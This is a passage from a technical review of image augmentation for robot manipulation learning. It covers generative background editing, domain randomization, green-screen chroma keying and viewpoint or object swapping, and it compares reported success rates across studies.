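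The researchers recorded ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks and edited each demonstration 100 times. On the robot, the resulting policy succeeded in 85% of trials in unseen environments, 52% with an unseen receptacle and 45% with an unseen object to pick up. They also compared it with a policy trained without edits, this time by checking the points each policy chose against the correct ones. With the edits, the score rose from 38% to 80% for environments, from 8% to 54% for receptacles and from 10% to 46% for objects to pick up. (The text gives 80% for environments, but the per-task scores average 90%.) Each task had only five scenes of each kind.

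In simulation, pasting random photographs behind the objects worked about as well as GenAug in unseen environments. One type of policy, trained on 100 demonstrations using only colour images, succeeded 79.1% of the time with random photographs and 77.6% with GenAug. With unseen receptacles, however, it succeeded 35.5% of the time with random photographs and 83.6% with GenAug. This is expected, since a new background contains no information about new objects.

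All hundred real demonstrations came from the same table, so the policy could not have used the background to identify the task. The experiment therefore shows that edits help with unfamiliar scenery, but not that they remove a shortcut. Most experiments in this literature have the same limitation.

### ROSIE: new tasks, new backgrounds and a cluttered drawer

In *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) automated the procedure and applied it to full recordings. Their system, ROSIE, edits the data used to train Google's RT-1 policy, which consists of about 130,000 demonstrations with 744 instructions. ROSIE needs no depth map or object models.

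ROSIE can edit a recording of an arm placing a can in an empty drawer so that the drawer already contains another object. The language model GPT-3 proposes what to add and which objects the detector, OWL-ViT, should look for. OWL-ViT finds the drawer, the arm and the can in every frame. ROSIE subtracts the arm and the can from the drawer's mask, and the inpainting model Imagen Editor paints the new object into the remaining area. The actions stay unchanged, and ROSIE rewrites the instruction only if the edit creates a new task. The researchers then fine-tuned RT-1 on equal parts original and edited episodes.

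They evaluated the policies on a physical robot over 243 episodes:

| Test | Episodes | Success without edits | Success with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object near an unseen container | 50 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Pick up an unseen cloth | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Place a can on an unseen plate | 16 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Place a can in an unseen sink | 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Pick up a can against new backgrounds | 80 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
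| Place a chip bag in a cluttered drawer | 40 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Pick up a can among unseen distractors | 27 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The most striking case is the sink. The RT-1 data contained no recordings in a sink, so Yu and colleagues edited 779 episodes to replace the open drawer with a metal one, and the robot then put cans into a real sink. The cloth is a harder test of the action assumption because the recorded grasps were made for a bag of chips, but they evidently transferred well enough.

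For the first three tests, the researchers also trained a policy on the rewritten instructions with the original images. It scored 0.78, 0.30 and 0.25, so most of the improvement in those tests came from the new images. The background test had no such control. Its baseline was the pretrained RT-1 policy, but the other policy had also been fine-tuned on picking up cans, so some of the gain from 0.33 to 0.71 may come from that extra training.

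Edits barely changed the success rate for picking the can among distractors. The two rates correspond to 9 and 10 successes in 27 attempts. One possible reason is that the instruction was "pick coke can" and the added distractors were also coke cans. The recorded arm still moves to the original can, which is a correct action, but the edited image gives no basis for choosing that can over the others.

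The drawer test is the only one in the table that involves a spurious correlation. In the recordings, the drawer was empty until the robot placed the object in it, so an object in the drawer predicted that the task was finished. Yu and colleagues observed that the original policy tended to stop at once when the drawer already held something. Painting objects into the drawer at the start of an episode creates frames in which the drawer holds something but the task is unfinished. The success rate rose from 0.38 to 0.55, although for one of the four chip bags it fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

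A second experiment shows the same correlation in a success detector, a network that judges from images whether the robot completed its task. The researchers fine-tuned a detector based on the vision-language model CLIP on 22,764 episodes of placing objects in drawers. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that are detected). On 58 episodes with cluttered drawers, the detector scored 0.19. Adding training copies with chip bags painted into the drawer raised this to 0.45, and adding another set with soda cans raised it to 0.57. On episodes like those in the original training set, the score stayed at about 0.66.

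This matters for learned rewards because a success detector can replace the person who judges each attempt. A robot that learns by trial and error repeats whatever earns a reward. If the detector reports success because a can was already in the drawer, the robot earns the reward by doing nothing, and further training reinforces this behavior. Trial-and-error learning effectively searches for such errors, which copying demonstrations does not do. Yu and colleagues did not train a policy on their detector, and an F1 of 0.57 would still make it a poor reward in cluttered drawers.

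### RoboEngine: masks without special equipment

Other early methods depended on a green screen or on calibrated cameras to separate the robot from its surroundings. *RoboEngine* (Yuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) was designed to need neither. General-purpose segmentation models outlined robots poorly, so the researchers labelled the robots, including their wires, in 3,800 images from more than 35 robot datasets and fine-tuned a model on them. On scenes held out from training, the overlap between predicted and true masks, measured by a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the best existing model. A diffusion model fine-tuned on the same images then paints a background that fits around the robot and the task objects.

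The researchers recorded 50 demonstrations of folding a towel and 100 of putting a computer mouse on a pad, all in one scene. They trained on one edited copy of each demonstration in place of the original, and tested the towel policy in four new scenes and the mouse policy in two, with eight attempts per scene. Success at folding the towel rose from 15.6% without edits to 68.7% with them, and success at placing the mouse rose from 0% to 43.7%. Averaged over grasping and finishing in both tasks, success rose from 15.6% to 60.9%.

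Yuan and colleagues also tested the other kinds of edit with the same robot masks. Inpainting five irrelevant objects averaged 21.8%, partly because these edits often changed little of the image. Backgrounds generated without regard to the objects in front of them averaged 43.0%, and random textures averaged 48.4%. RoboEngine finished 2 more towels out of 32 and 3 more mouse placements out of 16 than random textures did, a small margin on which to base a preference for realism.

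Adding more edited copies brought smaller and smaller gains. In three of the towel scenes, the average score out of 6 was 1.6 without edits, 3.6 with one edited copy per demonstration, 4.2 with two and 4.4 with six.

### Flicker and disagreement between cameras

ROSIE and RoboEngine edit each frame separately. A prompt such as "a marble counter" fits many images, and the random noise z determines which one the generator produces. If each frame gets new noise, the veins in the marble change with every frame, about thirty times a second. Reusing the same noise helps only partly, because the arm moves between frames and changes the shape of the area to fill. Masks also flicker, because a segmentation model may miss a small object in one frame and detect it in the next.

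A second camera makes it harder to keep edits consistent. Most robots have at least one fixed camera and one on the wrist, and editing each view separately can put marble in one and grass in the other. The wrist camera also moves, so its edited background has to shift with the viewpoint as a real room would.

It is less clear how much harm the flicker does. Yu and colleagues acknowledge it but saw no drop in performance with RT-1. Yuan and colleagues avoided the issue by giving their policy one frame at a time from one camera. Such a policy never compares frames, so it cannot detect flicker, and a different marble in every frame just adds variety.

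Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on disagreement between cameras in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?*, using a simulator in place of the generator. They replayed recorded demonstrations of seven LIBERO tasks and changed the scenery seen by a fixed camera and a wrist camera. In one condition both views received the same random textures and lighting, and in the other each view received its own. Each camera's range of textures and lighting was the same in both conditions, so only the agreement between the views differed.

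A version of Diffusion Policy did not clearly perform worse when its views showed different scenery. Success was 0.64 points higher with mismatched scenery, with a 90% interval from 2.09 points lower to 3.43 points higher. Adding an object to only one view made no difference on average. Success was 1.85 points higher when the target's colour differed between views, but that interval also included zero. However, when both views showed the target 10 cm from its true position, success was 3.3 points lower if the two displacements pointed in different directions than if they pointed in the same direction (90% interval 0.64 to 6.28 points lower).

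All 896 policies in the study used small image networks trained from scratch in simulation, and Jiang and colleagues caution against extending the averages to VLAs or physical robots. The study also measures only the net effect of mismatched views, which contain more combinations of scenery, and that variety may offset some of the harm. *Pose6DAug* (2026), which swaps objects by moving an explicit 3D model along the robot's path, makes a common argument for more elaborate editors. It argues that editing view by view makes an object's scale, position and appearance inconsistent and so degrades learning. Despite the study's limits, Jiang's results support that concern for position but give little reason to worry about appearance.

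### Generating the whole video at once

A video diffusion model produces many frames together, so a surface's appearance in one frame constrains its appearance in the next. Each frame has to match an action, but it is difficult to make the video follow the robot's motion exactly. *CRAFT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses outlines to do this. The researchers build a simulated copy of a real workspace, replay the demonstrations in it with varied object positions, and keep the attempts that succeed. An edge detector reduces the simulated video to line drawings, which the diffusion model uses to generate a realistic video. The lines fix the contours of arms and objects but leave colour and texture free. To keep the camera views consistent, the researchers tile up to four of them into one image and generate them together.

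CRAFT takes its actions from a simulator, so it assumes that the simulated physics matches the real robot's, rather than that a recorded action still fits an edited scene. The method can produce new motions, but it needs 3D models of all the objects.

In a simulated bowl-stacking task, generating the training videos from edge outlines instead of raw simulator images raised the policy's success rate from 10.3% to 21.6%. Demonstrations collected directly on the target robot gave 59.0%, so the generated videos were still a poor one-for-one substitute.

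On a physical two-armed robot tested against new backgrounds, CRAFT succeeded in 18, 15 and 10 of 20 attempts on three tasks, compared with 4, 5 and 6 for RoboEngine and 4, 0 and 0 without augmentation. Chen and colleagues attribute RoboEngine's failures to segmentation errors and inconsistent frames. But the CRAFT policies trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations in addition to the real ones, while the RoboEngine policies trained on only 50 or 100 demonstrations, so quantity alone could explain much of the gap. In the simulated bowl task, CRAFT's success rate rose from 21.6% to 86.0% when the researchers expanded the data to 1,000 demonstrations with varied positions, lighting and backgrounds.

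*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi et al., 2026) applies the same idea to real recordings without a simulator or masks. It extracts edges from the recorded frames, has a vision-language model change one attribute in a description of the scene, and generates a new video that follows the original edges. It keeps the recorded actions, and the vision-language model rewrites the instruction to match the new description. Because the generator redraws everything, including the robot, the method doesn't strictly preserve the task objects, and their contours can drift. The rewritten instruction can also be wrong, because the vision-language model never checks the finished video.

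In one physical experiment, all 100 recorded demonstrations used black objects, and Kim and colleagues added seven recoloured copies of each demonstration. Success rose from 0 to 19 of 40 attempts with objects in new colours and stayed about the same with black objects (21 and 23 of 40). In another, 43 demonstrations showed a red cube, and the edited copies showed a blue cube with the word "blue" in the instruction. When the robot was shown both cubes and told to take the blue one, success rose from 0 to 9 of 21 attempts.

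That may not be instruction following, because every training scene contained a single cube and a policy could fit all of them without using the colour word. A trial with both cubes on the table and the word "red" would show whether the policy follows the word or prefers blue. Kim and colleagues report no such trial.

Other systems differ mainly in what they fix before generating the rest. *RoboRender* (2026) starts from simulated demonstrations and conditions its video model on depth and robot masks. *ExoGS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the robot, objects and room as editable 3D assets, so that every view shows the same edit. In *Repurposing Video Diffusion for Embodiment-Aware Robot Data Synthesis*, Ye, Xue and colleagues (2025) render only the moving arm and use the model to generate a scene around it. They found that a model that generates a long video in pieces can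 put a bowl somewhere plausible that the arm never reaches, so the arm later pours its apple slices somewhere else. Giving the model the whole planned trajectory in advance reduces such errors.

### Augmentron: one generated scene for every frame

New scenery that has to stay the same throughout a recording can be generated just once. Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues do this in *Augmentron* (November 2026). They first compute an almost empty picture of the workspace. For each pixel of a fixed camera, they take up to 96 frames, discard those in which the robot or a task object covers the pixel, and use the median of the rest. An image model then edits this picture according to a prompt and produces six images that form the walls, floor and ceiling of a new room.

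For a fixed camera, the system uses the edited picture as the background of every frame. For a wrist camera, it calculates the camera's position at each moment from the joint angles and uses ordinary rendering to show the new room or table surface from there. It then pastes the original pixels of the robot and the task objects on top. All cameras show the same scene by construction if the calibration is accurate and the table is flat.

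The researchers tested this on 1,793 real demonstrations (9.16 hours) of placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. They fine-tuned π0.5 separately for each task. One recipe used all the real demonstrations, and the other replaced half of them with edited versions, half of which had a new room and half a new table surface. Both recipes used the same amount of data and the same training schedule. Each policy then made 50 attempts per task in the original setup, with unfamiliar objects on the table, and with a reflective steel surface in place of the wooden one.

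| Test | Training data | Cup | Towel | Flower | Pooled (150 rollouts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | real only | 86% | 68% | 46% | 66.7% |
| Original setup | half edited | 72% | 88% | 70% | 76.7% |
| Distractors | real only | 16% | 26% | 12% | 18.0% |
| Distractors | half edited | 52% | 52% | 32% | 45.3% |
| Steel surface | real only | 78% | 54% | 20% | 50.7% |
| Steel surface | half edited | 80% | 94% | 28% | 67.3% |

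Success on the cup task in the original setup fell from 86% to 72%, contrary to the paper's introduction, which describes an improvement across all tasks in all three conditions. Each success rate is based on 50 attempts, so the fall could be due to chance, but so could some of the smaller gains.

The pooled results are firmer. The difference between two pooled rates has a standard error of roughly 5 points, so the gain is about five standard errors with distractors, three on steel and two in the original setup. These standard errors account only for chance variation between attempts. Tandon and colleagues trained one network per task and recipe, always with the same random seed, and another seed might have changed any of these figures.

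Each policy learned a single task, so the scenery could not have signaled which task to perform. Performance still fell from 66.7% to 18.0% with distractors, a serious failure that π0.5's broad pretraining did little to prevent. Repainting rooms and table surfaces helped a lot with loose objects, even though the edits were not designed to vary them. One explanation is that the policy came to depend less on everything outside the protected area.

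A second comparison used 45,000 training steps instead of 30,000, and every recipe in it kept all the real demonstrations and added edited ones. The "masked noise" recipe covered everything except the robot and the task objects with static, large pixels, blur, black or shifted colours. These edits were not meant to look realistic.

| Training data | Volume | Original setup | Distractors | Steel surface |
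|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real + Augmentron | 3× | 71.3% | 66.0% | 60.7% |
| Real + masked noise | 2× | 68.7% | 52.0% | 48.0% |
| Real + RoboEngine | 2× | 57.3% | 53.3% | 41.3% |

Augmentron has the highest pooled rate in every column, but it also used two edited copies of each demonstration instead of one. All three recipes trained for the same number of steps, so the extra copies meant more varied scenery and a smaller share of real frames. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that variety from the effect of consistent views.

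The lead over masked noise also depends heavily on one task. With Augmentron, the robot put the flower in the vase in 60%, 44% and 28% of attempts across the three conditions, compared with 26%, 6% and 6% with noise. For the cup and towel tasks together, noise was ahead in the original setup (90% against 77%), about even when distractors were present (75% against 77%) and behind on steel (69% against 77%). Inserting a thin stem may require a coherent scene in the wrist camera's view, but with one checkpoint per recipe, the difference could equally be due to chance variation between training runs.

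More edited data was not always better. The 30,000-step intermediate checkpoint of the triple-volume Augmentron recipe reached 68.0% in the original setup, 50.7% with distractors and 58.7% on steel. It beat the half-edited recipe only in the distractor setting, but the two are not strictly comparable because the checkpoint's learning rate was following the longer schedule.

### The cost in computing time

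Augmentron's clearest advantage is speed. GenAug took about 30 seconds per scene, or around eight hours for 1,000 edited scenes, which was acceptable when a demonstration was one image. A one-minute recording from four cameras at 30 frames per second contains 7,200 images, which would take 60 hours at that rate.

Tandon and colleagues timed three systems on the same half hour of four-camera recordings, using eight H100 GPUs. Augmentron took 0.47 hours and RoboEngine took 8.14. Cosmos-Transfer1, a video diffusion model from NVIDIA, took 10.31 hours for one camera, from which the researchers estimate 23.79 hours for all four. At these rates, one edited copy of their full dataset would take Augmentron under nine hours, RoboEngine about six days and Cosmos-Transfer1 about eighteen days. Once Augmentron has generated a scene, a longer recording mainly adds rendering time, whereas the other two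 systems have to generate every additional frame.

The generator also accounted for most of RoboEngine's processing time in Yuan and colleagues' own measurements. A frame took 2.17 seconds with a generated background and 0.97 seconds with a random texture, and presumably nearly all of those 0.97 seconds went to computing the mask. They recommend random textures or photographs to anyone short of computing power.

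## Randomizing backgrounds and textures without realism

Random textures predate generated backgrounds. They come from domain randomization, a technique for training robots in simulated scenes that don't have to look real. For each training example, the simulator randomizes the textures, lighting and camera settings independently of the task, so that only the task-relevant factors predict the action.

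Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write the quantity to minimise as

E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E_{x∼p(x|ξ)} ℓ(f(x), y) ],

where ξ stands for the randomized settings, x is an image rendered with them, y is the correct output and ℓ is the loss of the network f. The distribution p(ξ) should be wide enough for real images to fall within the range it produces. To break a spurious correlation, p(ξ) must also be the same for every task. The random textures also have to replace the original tables in every frame, or the hybrid rule from the cup example will still fit the data.

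### Origins in simulation

*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces domain randomization to 1997, when Jakobi proposed it for robot controllers evolved in a simulator. Jakobi wanted to completely randomize the parts of the simulator that had no basis in reality and slightly vary the rest.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate a geometric object, such as a cone or a cube, in a single camera image. All training images came from a simple renderer. The table, floor, robot and every object had a random flat colour, gradient or checkerboard pattern. The lights, camera position and number of distractors also varied. On 480 real webcam images, the networks were off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that planned its grasps from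 their output picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts.

With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell substantially when the scenes used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving distractor objects out of training raised the error from 1.8 to 7.2 cm in tests with other objects on the table, but only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm when the target stood alone.

Random changes can also be useless if nobody selects them, as Pashevich, Strudel and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning to Augment Synthetic Images for Sim2Real Policy Transfer*. They used depth images, which have no colours to randomize, so they defined eleven other operations, such as adding noise, blanking out rectangles or erasing the table, and searched for the best sequence of eight. To score a sequence, they trained a network to find a cube in augmented simulated images and measured its error on 200 real ones. They then used the best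 sequence to train robot policies entirely on simulated demonstrations.

| Augmentation | Error, simulated images | Error, real images | Pick up cube | Stack cubes | Put cup on plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 cm | 6.52 cm | 3/20 | 1/20 | 0/20 |
| Eight random operations | 6.56 cm | 5.77 cm | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Four handcrafted operations | 0.99 cm | 2.35 cm | 8/20 | 2/20 | 6/20 |
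| Eight learned operations | 1.31 cm | 1.09 cm | 19/20 | 18/20 | 15/20 |

For cube picking with handcrafted operations, the paper reports 8 successes in its text and 9 in its table. With randomly chosen operations, the network could not find the cube in simulation, presumably because the operations destroyed much of the information about where it was. The learned sequence doubled the error in simulation but cut the error on real images to a sixth.

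### Randomization in current simulators

Simulators now offer this kind of randomization as a standard feature. *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a simulator and benchmark for two-armed robots, randomizes clutter, background textures, lighting, table height and the wording of instructions. It excludes distractors that resemble the target because they would make it unclear what the robot should pick up. *SimVLA* (2026) trains a mobile kitchen robot in simulation and draws object colours from the full range a screen can show. It also scales light brightness by a factor of about 0.35 to 2.8 and rotates the camera by up to 5 degrees.

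Randomization can also test a policy. *FAVR* (2026) uses the RoboTwin protocol of adapting a policy on clean demonstrations and evaluating it in randomized scenes. In these scenes, each wall and tabletop has about a 2% chance of keeping its default look, and the simulator tries to place ten distractors on the table.

*GreenWAM* (2026) varied one factor at a time, because the success rate from a test that changes several at once does not show which change lowered it. New background textures lowered success by 12% and a different table height by 8%, while distractors and lighting changed it by less than 1%. Training with replaced backgrounds raised success in randomized scenes by 13.1% and left it unchanged in clean ones. Such edits can't help with table height, because a table 3 cm higher requires a different motion and the edited demonstrations keep the recorded one.

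A simulator has an advantage over edited recordings because it can compute a new motion for each table. Jin and colleagues trained VLAs in simulation and ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots. Varying table height and camera position improved the results more than varying textures or lighting did. They also found that drawing new settings for every frame worked better than drawing them once per episode, and suggest that this directs the policy's attention to the relevant objects. If a background stays the same throughout an episode, a network could memorise which motion goes with it, and changing the settings in every frame prevents this.

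### Filming demonstrations against a green screen

A recorded demonstration can't be re-rendered with a different background. In *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation*, Teoh, Patidar and colleagues (2024) used a technique from film studios instead. They covered everything except the robot and the task objects with green screens, then separated the green background from the rest by chroma keying, which selects pixels by their colour.

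The GreenAug method has three variants. One fills the green area with random textures from a library of 5,771. Another uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill it with a photorealistic kitchen, bedroom or other room. The third trains a separate network to recognise the background and paints it black, both in training and when the robot is working.

The researchers compared these with no augmentation and with standard image changes (small shifts and colour distortions). They also compared them with their own version of the generative editing in GenAug and ROSIE, which used an object detector and a segmentation model to find the pixels to protect. The eight tasks included opening a drawer, stacking cups, sweeping up coffee beans and putting a pair of jeans in a laundry basket. Each policy learned one task from 50 demonstrations and made 25 attempts in each of three unseen rooms.

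| Training images | Unseen rooms, reported average | Unseen rooms, green-screen footage only | Original green-screen scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 55% | 60% | 95.5% |
| Standard image changes | 70% | 77% | 93.5% |
| Generative editing | 75% | 82% | 90.5% |
| GreenAug, generated backgrounds | 77% | 77% | 90.0% |
| GreenAug, random textures | 91% | 91% | 95.5% |
| GreenAug, learned background mask | 58% | 58% | 93.0% |

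The reported averages for the first three rows also include policies trained on footage from an ordinary living room, where GreenAug can't work. Those policies did worse, which exaggerates GreenAug's advantage. On green-screen footage alone, random textures lead generative editing by 9 points instead of 16. The lead is still clear, since each of these averages covers 600 attempts.

In the original scene, the policy trained with random textures did as well as the one trained without augmentation. The learned mask also worked there but failed in new rooms, where the masking network often left parts of the background visible. The policy then received images unlike any in its training data.

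Even without augmentation, policies trained on green-screen footage succeeded in 60% of attempts in the unseen rooms, compared with 50% for those trained in the living room. A plain green background contains no furniture that a policy could learn to use as a landmark.

The method also worked with reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trial and error. A second type of robot started from 24 demonstrations and practised for 20 minutes, taking the lid off a saucepan on a green cloth. In a new scene, it succeeded 64% of the time when trained with random textures and 12% of the time when trained without them.

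Random textures took 0.009 seconds per frame, compared with 0.882 seconds for generated backgrounds on the green screen and 2.53 seconds for generative editing. The 50 cup-stacking demonstrations average 590 steps from three cameras, or about 88,500 images in total. Processing them all would take 13 minutes with random textures and about 62 hours with generative editing.

In two of the tasks, Teoh and colleagues also varied the share of frames with a random texture. Success in unseen rooms was 48% with none, 73% with a quarter or half of the frames, 77% with three quarters and 87% with all. Editing a quarter of the frames therefore brought most of the gain, but leaving the rest unedited still lowered success. This matters in practice because a moving wrist camera can easily capture areas beyond the edge of a green screen.

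As in most experiments with edited scenery, each policy learned one task against one background, so these results show that the policies are robust to new rooms, but not that editing the scenery removed a shortcut.

### Greater variety or cleaner masks

Teoh and colleagues suggest that random textures may have worked better than realistic kitchens because they offered a wider range of colours and patterns. Another possible explanation is that chroma keying produced cleaner masks than the object detector, which made mistakes in the wrist cameras' views and sometimes let the generator paint over the gripper.

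Within GreenAug, random textures beat generated backgrounds even though both used chroma keying, so masks can't explain the difference. Random textures were ahead in seven of the eight tasks and tied in the other. The largest gap, 95% to 49%, was in putting a toy bear in a basket, but the average lead is still over 9 points without that task. Cleaner masks also didn't improve results with generated backgrounds, which reached 77% with chroma keying and 82% with detected masks on the same green-screen footage.

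The experiment with different kinds of texture supports the idea that variety helps. It used the same two tasks as the experiment on the share of edited frames, and each set contained 5,771 textures.

| Background | Average entropy | Success in unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited green screen | not given | 48% |
| Solid colours | 0 bits | 65% |
| Perlin noise (computer-generated cloudy patterns) | 4.45 bits | 66% |
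| Varied textures | 6.81 bits | 87% |

Teoh and colleagues conclude that more random textures work better. The entropy figures fit that conclusion only loosely, since Perlin noise has far more entropy than solid colours but did no better. The last set may have helped because of its variety of edges and shapes, which entropy doesn't measure.

The generated backgrounds were less varied in one respect, because their prompts named only five kinds of room. The generator also did poorly at continuing a scene plausibly in close-up views from the wrist. So the comparison shows that those particular images were worse than random textures, but not that realism doesn't matter.

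### The case for realism

Yuan and colleagues argue that a policy should work better the more its training backgrounds resemble the places where the robot will operate. Their comparison partly supports this. RoboEngine's backgrounds, which fit around the objects, beat random textures. Backgrounds generated without regard to the objects did no better than random textures or ordinary photographs (44.5%), and these three methods each finished 20 of 32 towels. Both generators drew their prompts from the same pool, so more varied prompts can't explain RoboEngine's advantage.

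Newer results reverse the 2024 ranking more clearly. In *RoboAug*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five tasks on each of two robots against ten unseen backgrounds. They kept the original demonstrations and added five edited copies of each.

| Method | UR-5e arm | AgileX two-armed robot |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 21% | 17% |
| Random textures, RoboEngine masks | 26% | 26% |
| Generated backgrounds, RoboEngine masks | 40% | 35% |
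| GenAug | 40% | 39% |
| RoboAug | 68% | 70% |

The second and third rows differ only in the background, and here the generated backgrounds scored higher than the random textures. Yuan and colleagues took RoboEngine's textures from the same library that GreenAug used in 2024, so the textures were not obviously worse this time. The unedited originals and the automatic masks may partly explain the low scores with random textures, but both were also used with the generated backgrounds.

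RoboAug's own lead has several causes. It also trains the policy with a contrastive loss, which teaches the network to represent the same object similarly in different images. In a separate test of two tasks with new backgrounds, distractors and lighting, success was 15% with neither this loss nor RoboAug's backgrounds, 33% with the loss alone, 55% with the backgrounds alone and 68% with both. Without the loss, RoboEngine's generator reached 35%, compared with RoboAug's 55%, so RoboAug's images and masks account for much of the improvement. With RoboAug's backgrounds and loss, success was 55% using masks from a detector alone, 68% using RoboAug's own masks and 75% using perfect ones. Each of these figures comes from only 40 attempts, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

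RoboAug's backgrounds are realistic only in a limited sense. Stable Diffusion 3 generates a complete image from one of 500 descriptions, nearly all of wood or stone surfaces, and RoboAug pastes the robot and objects on top. Nothing ensures that the objects appear to rest on the surface, and the background changes with every frame. The method resembles GreenAug with a better texture library, which may also happen to match the test tables.

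Realism seems to matter more when the whole image is synthetic. *RoboRender* turns simulated demonstrations into photorealistic video, and policies trained on that video succeeded in 71% of attempts on real robots, compared with roughly 20% for policies trained with random object textures and lighting and roughly 10% for those trained on plain simulator images. The comparison does not isolate realism, because the generated videos also varied the backgrounds and could include extra objects. Jin and colleagues varied rendering quality directly and found that more realistic images and physics consistently helped, but with diminishing returns.

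These results and GreenAug's could both hold if the robot and the task objects need to look real but the background doesn't. GreenAug always keeps the real pixels of the robot and objects, whereas a policy trained on plain simulator images has never seen a real gripper or cup. Results from Kim and colleagues, whose generator redraws everything, including the robot, provide some support for this. On the standard LIBERO tasks, a policy trained only on redrawn demonstrations succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 96.9% for one trained on the originals. A policy trained on an equal mixture of the two reached 96.5%, and on versions of the tasks with changed scenery, cameras and lighting it did better than the one trained on the originals alone (85.5% against 82.3%). They did not test random textures.

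A direct test would compare backgrounds from a current generator with random textures behind the same green-screen footage. *FreeCHROMA* (2026) could supply the generated backgrounds, since it can place a recorded foreground in a scene taken from one to three reference photographs and match the lighting. Its robot examples are selected videos, and no policy was trained on them. *AffordSim* (2026) offers both random textures and backgrounds reconstructed from 10 to 20 photographs of the room where the robot will work, so the same comparison is possible in simulation.

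### Randomizing a factor that matters

Chroma keying can also change an object's appearance. Teoh and colleagues used it to give a green cup random surface textures when training a policy to put the cup in a drawer, then tested the policy on other objects.

| Test object | No augmentation | Random textures | Generated surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cups | 95% | 83% | 80% |
| Two cans | 38% | 46% | 40% |
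| Two cubes | 0% | 32% | 52% |
| Soft toy | 0% | 84% | 72% |

The policy trained with random textures could pick up a soft toy but was worse at picking up cups. Success fell from 96% to 88% on the green cup used in training, and from 94% to 80% on the blue and orange cups.

The policy without augmentation already handled cups of other colours but never succeeded with a green cube, so it must have relied on the cup's shape more than its colour. Teoh and colleagues think strong augmentation confused the policy about shapes. That is plausible, because a flat texture pasted over a cup leaves its outline visible but hides the shading that shows its rim and depth. A policy that reaches for any object of about the right size will pick up a toy more often and place its fingers on a cup less precisely.

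Tobin and colleagues deliberately made a similar trade. They gave the target a random colour in every image, so their network had to find it by shape and size. This worked because the objects had different shapes, but the network could not have picked out the red one of two cubes that differed only in colour.

Suppose a robot faces a red cup and a blue cup, and the instruction is always "pick up the blue cup". The blue cup is equally often on the left and on the right. An editor swaps the two colours in a share q of the demonstrations but keeps the instruction and the recorded motion. The arm then reaches for the blue cup in only 1 − q of the data, and the colours carry 1 − h(q) bits of information about where the arm goes, where h is the binary entropy function. This is 1 bit without edits, 0.53 bits at q = 0.1 and zero at q = 0.5. At q = 0.5, even an ideal policy can only guess, and one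 trained on squared error would aim between the cups.

This is the same calculation that showed how repainting the table removes the link between cloth and tray. Random edits weaken any link between the edited factor and the action, whether that link is spurious or essential to the task. To vary the cups' colours safely, the editor would also have to change the instruction so that it still names the cup the arm picks up.

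## Swapping viewpoints, objects and instructions between tasks

Targeted edits, unlike random ones, require knowing which cue the policy uses. The editor lists the factors that vary in the demonstrations and checks which values occur together. The cup recordings lack the left tray on bare wood and the right tray on blue cloth, so the editor creates those two combinations to remove the link between table surface and task.

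An editor can create a missing combination by changing different parts of a demonstration, and the choice determines what else has to change:

| What the editor swaps | Image | Instruction | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | changes | stays | stays |
| Robot | changes | stays | stays, as a movement of the gripper |
| Target object | changes | changes | stays |
| Instruction | stays | changes | changes |

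Targeted edits remove only the links that someone has noticed. If the team also turned on a lamp every Tuesday, swapping the tables would leave the lamp as a perfect cue.

### Two cameras and a third object

Xing and colleagues tried two remedies in the experiment where π0 followed the camera position instead of the instruction. The two tasks were to put a bag of tissues on a plate and to put a bag of snacks on it. Both bags lay on the table in every demonstration. They recorded 20 demonstrations of the tissue task with the left camera and 20 of the snack task with the right camera. The crossed test paired each task with the other camera.

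The first remedy was to record a task with a third object from both cameras. The second needed no new recordings and used ZeroNVS, a diffusion model that generates new views of a scene from a single image, to redraw every left-camera image from the right camera's position and vice versa. The recorded action stays correct because the arm's path doesn't depend on the camera's position.

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success in the crossed test |
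|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The shortcut score is the average of the human ratings described earlier, where 1 means the robot clearly did the task that went with the camera. With ten trials for each crossed pairing, the success rates correspond to 4, 15 and 11 out of 20. Both remedies helped, but the difference between them could be due to chance. Adding the third object also added demonstrations, and Xing and colleagues report no control with the same number of extra demonstrations from a single camera.

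With generated views, the robot failed in 45% of trials although the shortcut score was only 0.15, so most of the remaining failures had a cause other than the shortcut. Perhaps the generated images were too imprecise to teach accurate grasping. The policy may also have learned a version of the hybrid rule from the cup example, because if it can tell real images from generated ones, it could keep using the camera as a cue in the real ones.

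### Exchanging a banana and a watermelon

For object swapping, Xing and colleagues made the correlation stronger. In one task, the arm put a banana on a plate in front of the left camera, on a yellow tablecloth. In the other, it put a watermelon on the plate in front of the right camera, with no tablecloth. Each scene contained only one fruit, and there were 20 demonstrations of each task. A policy could therefore fit the data by using the camera or the tablecloth, or by picking up whatever fruit was present.

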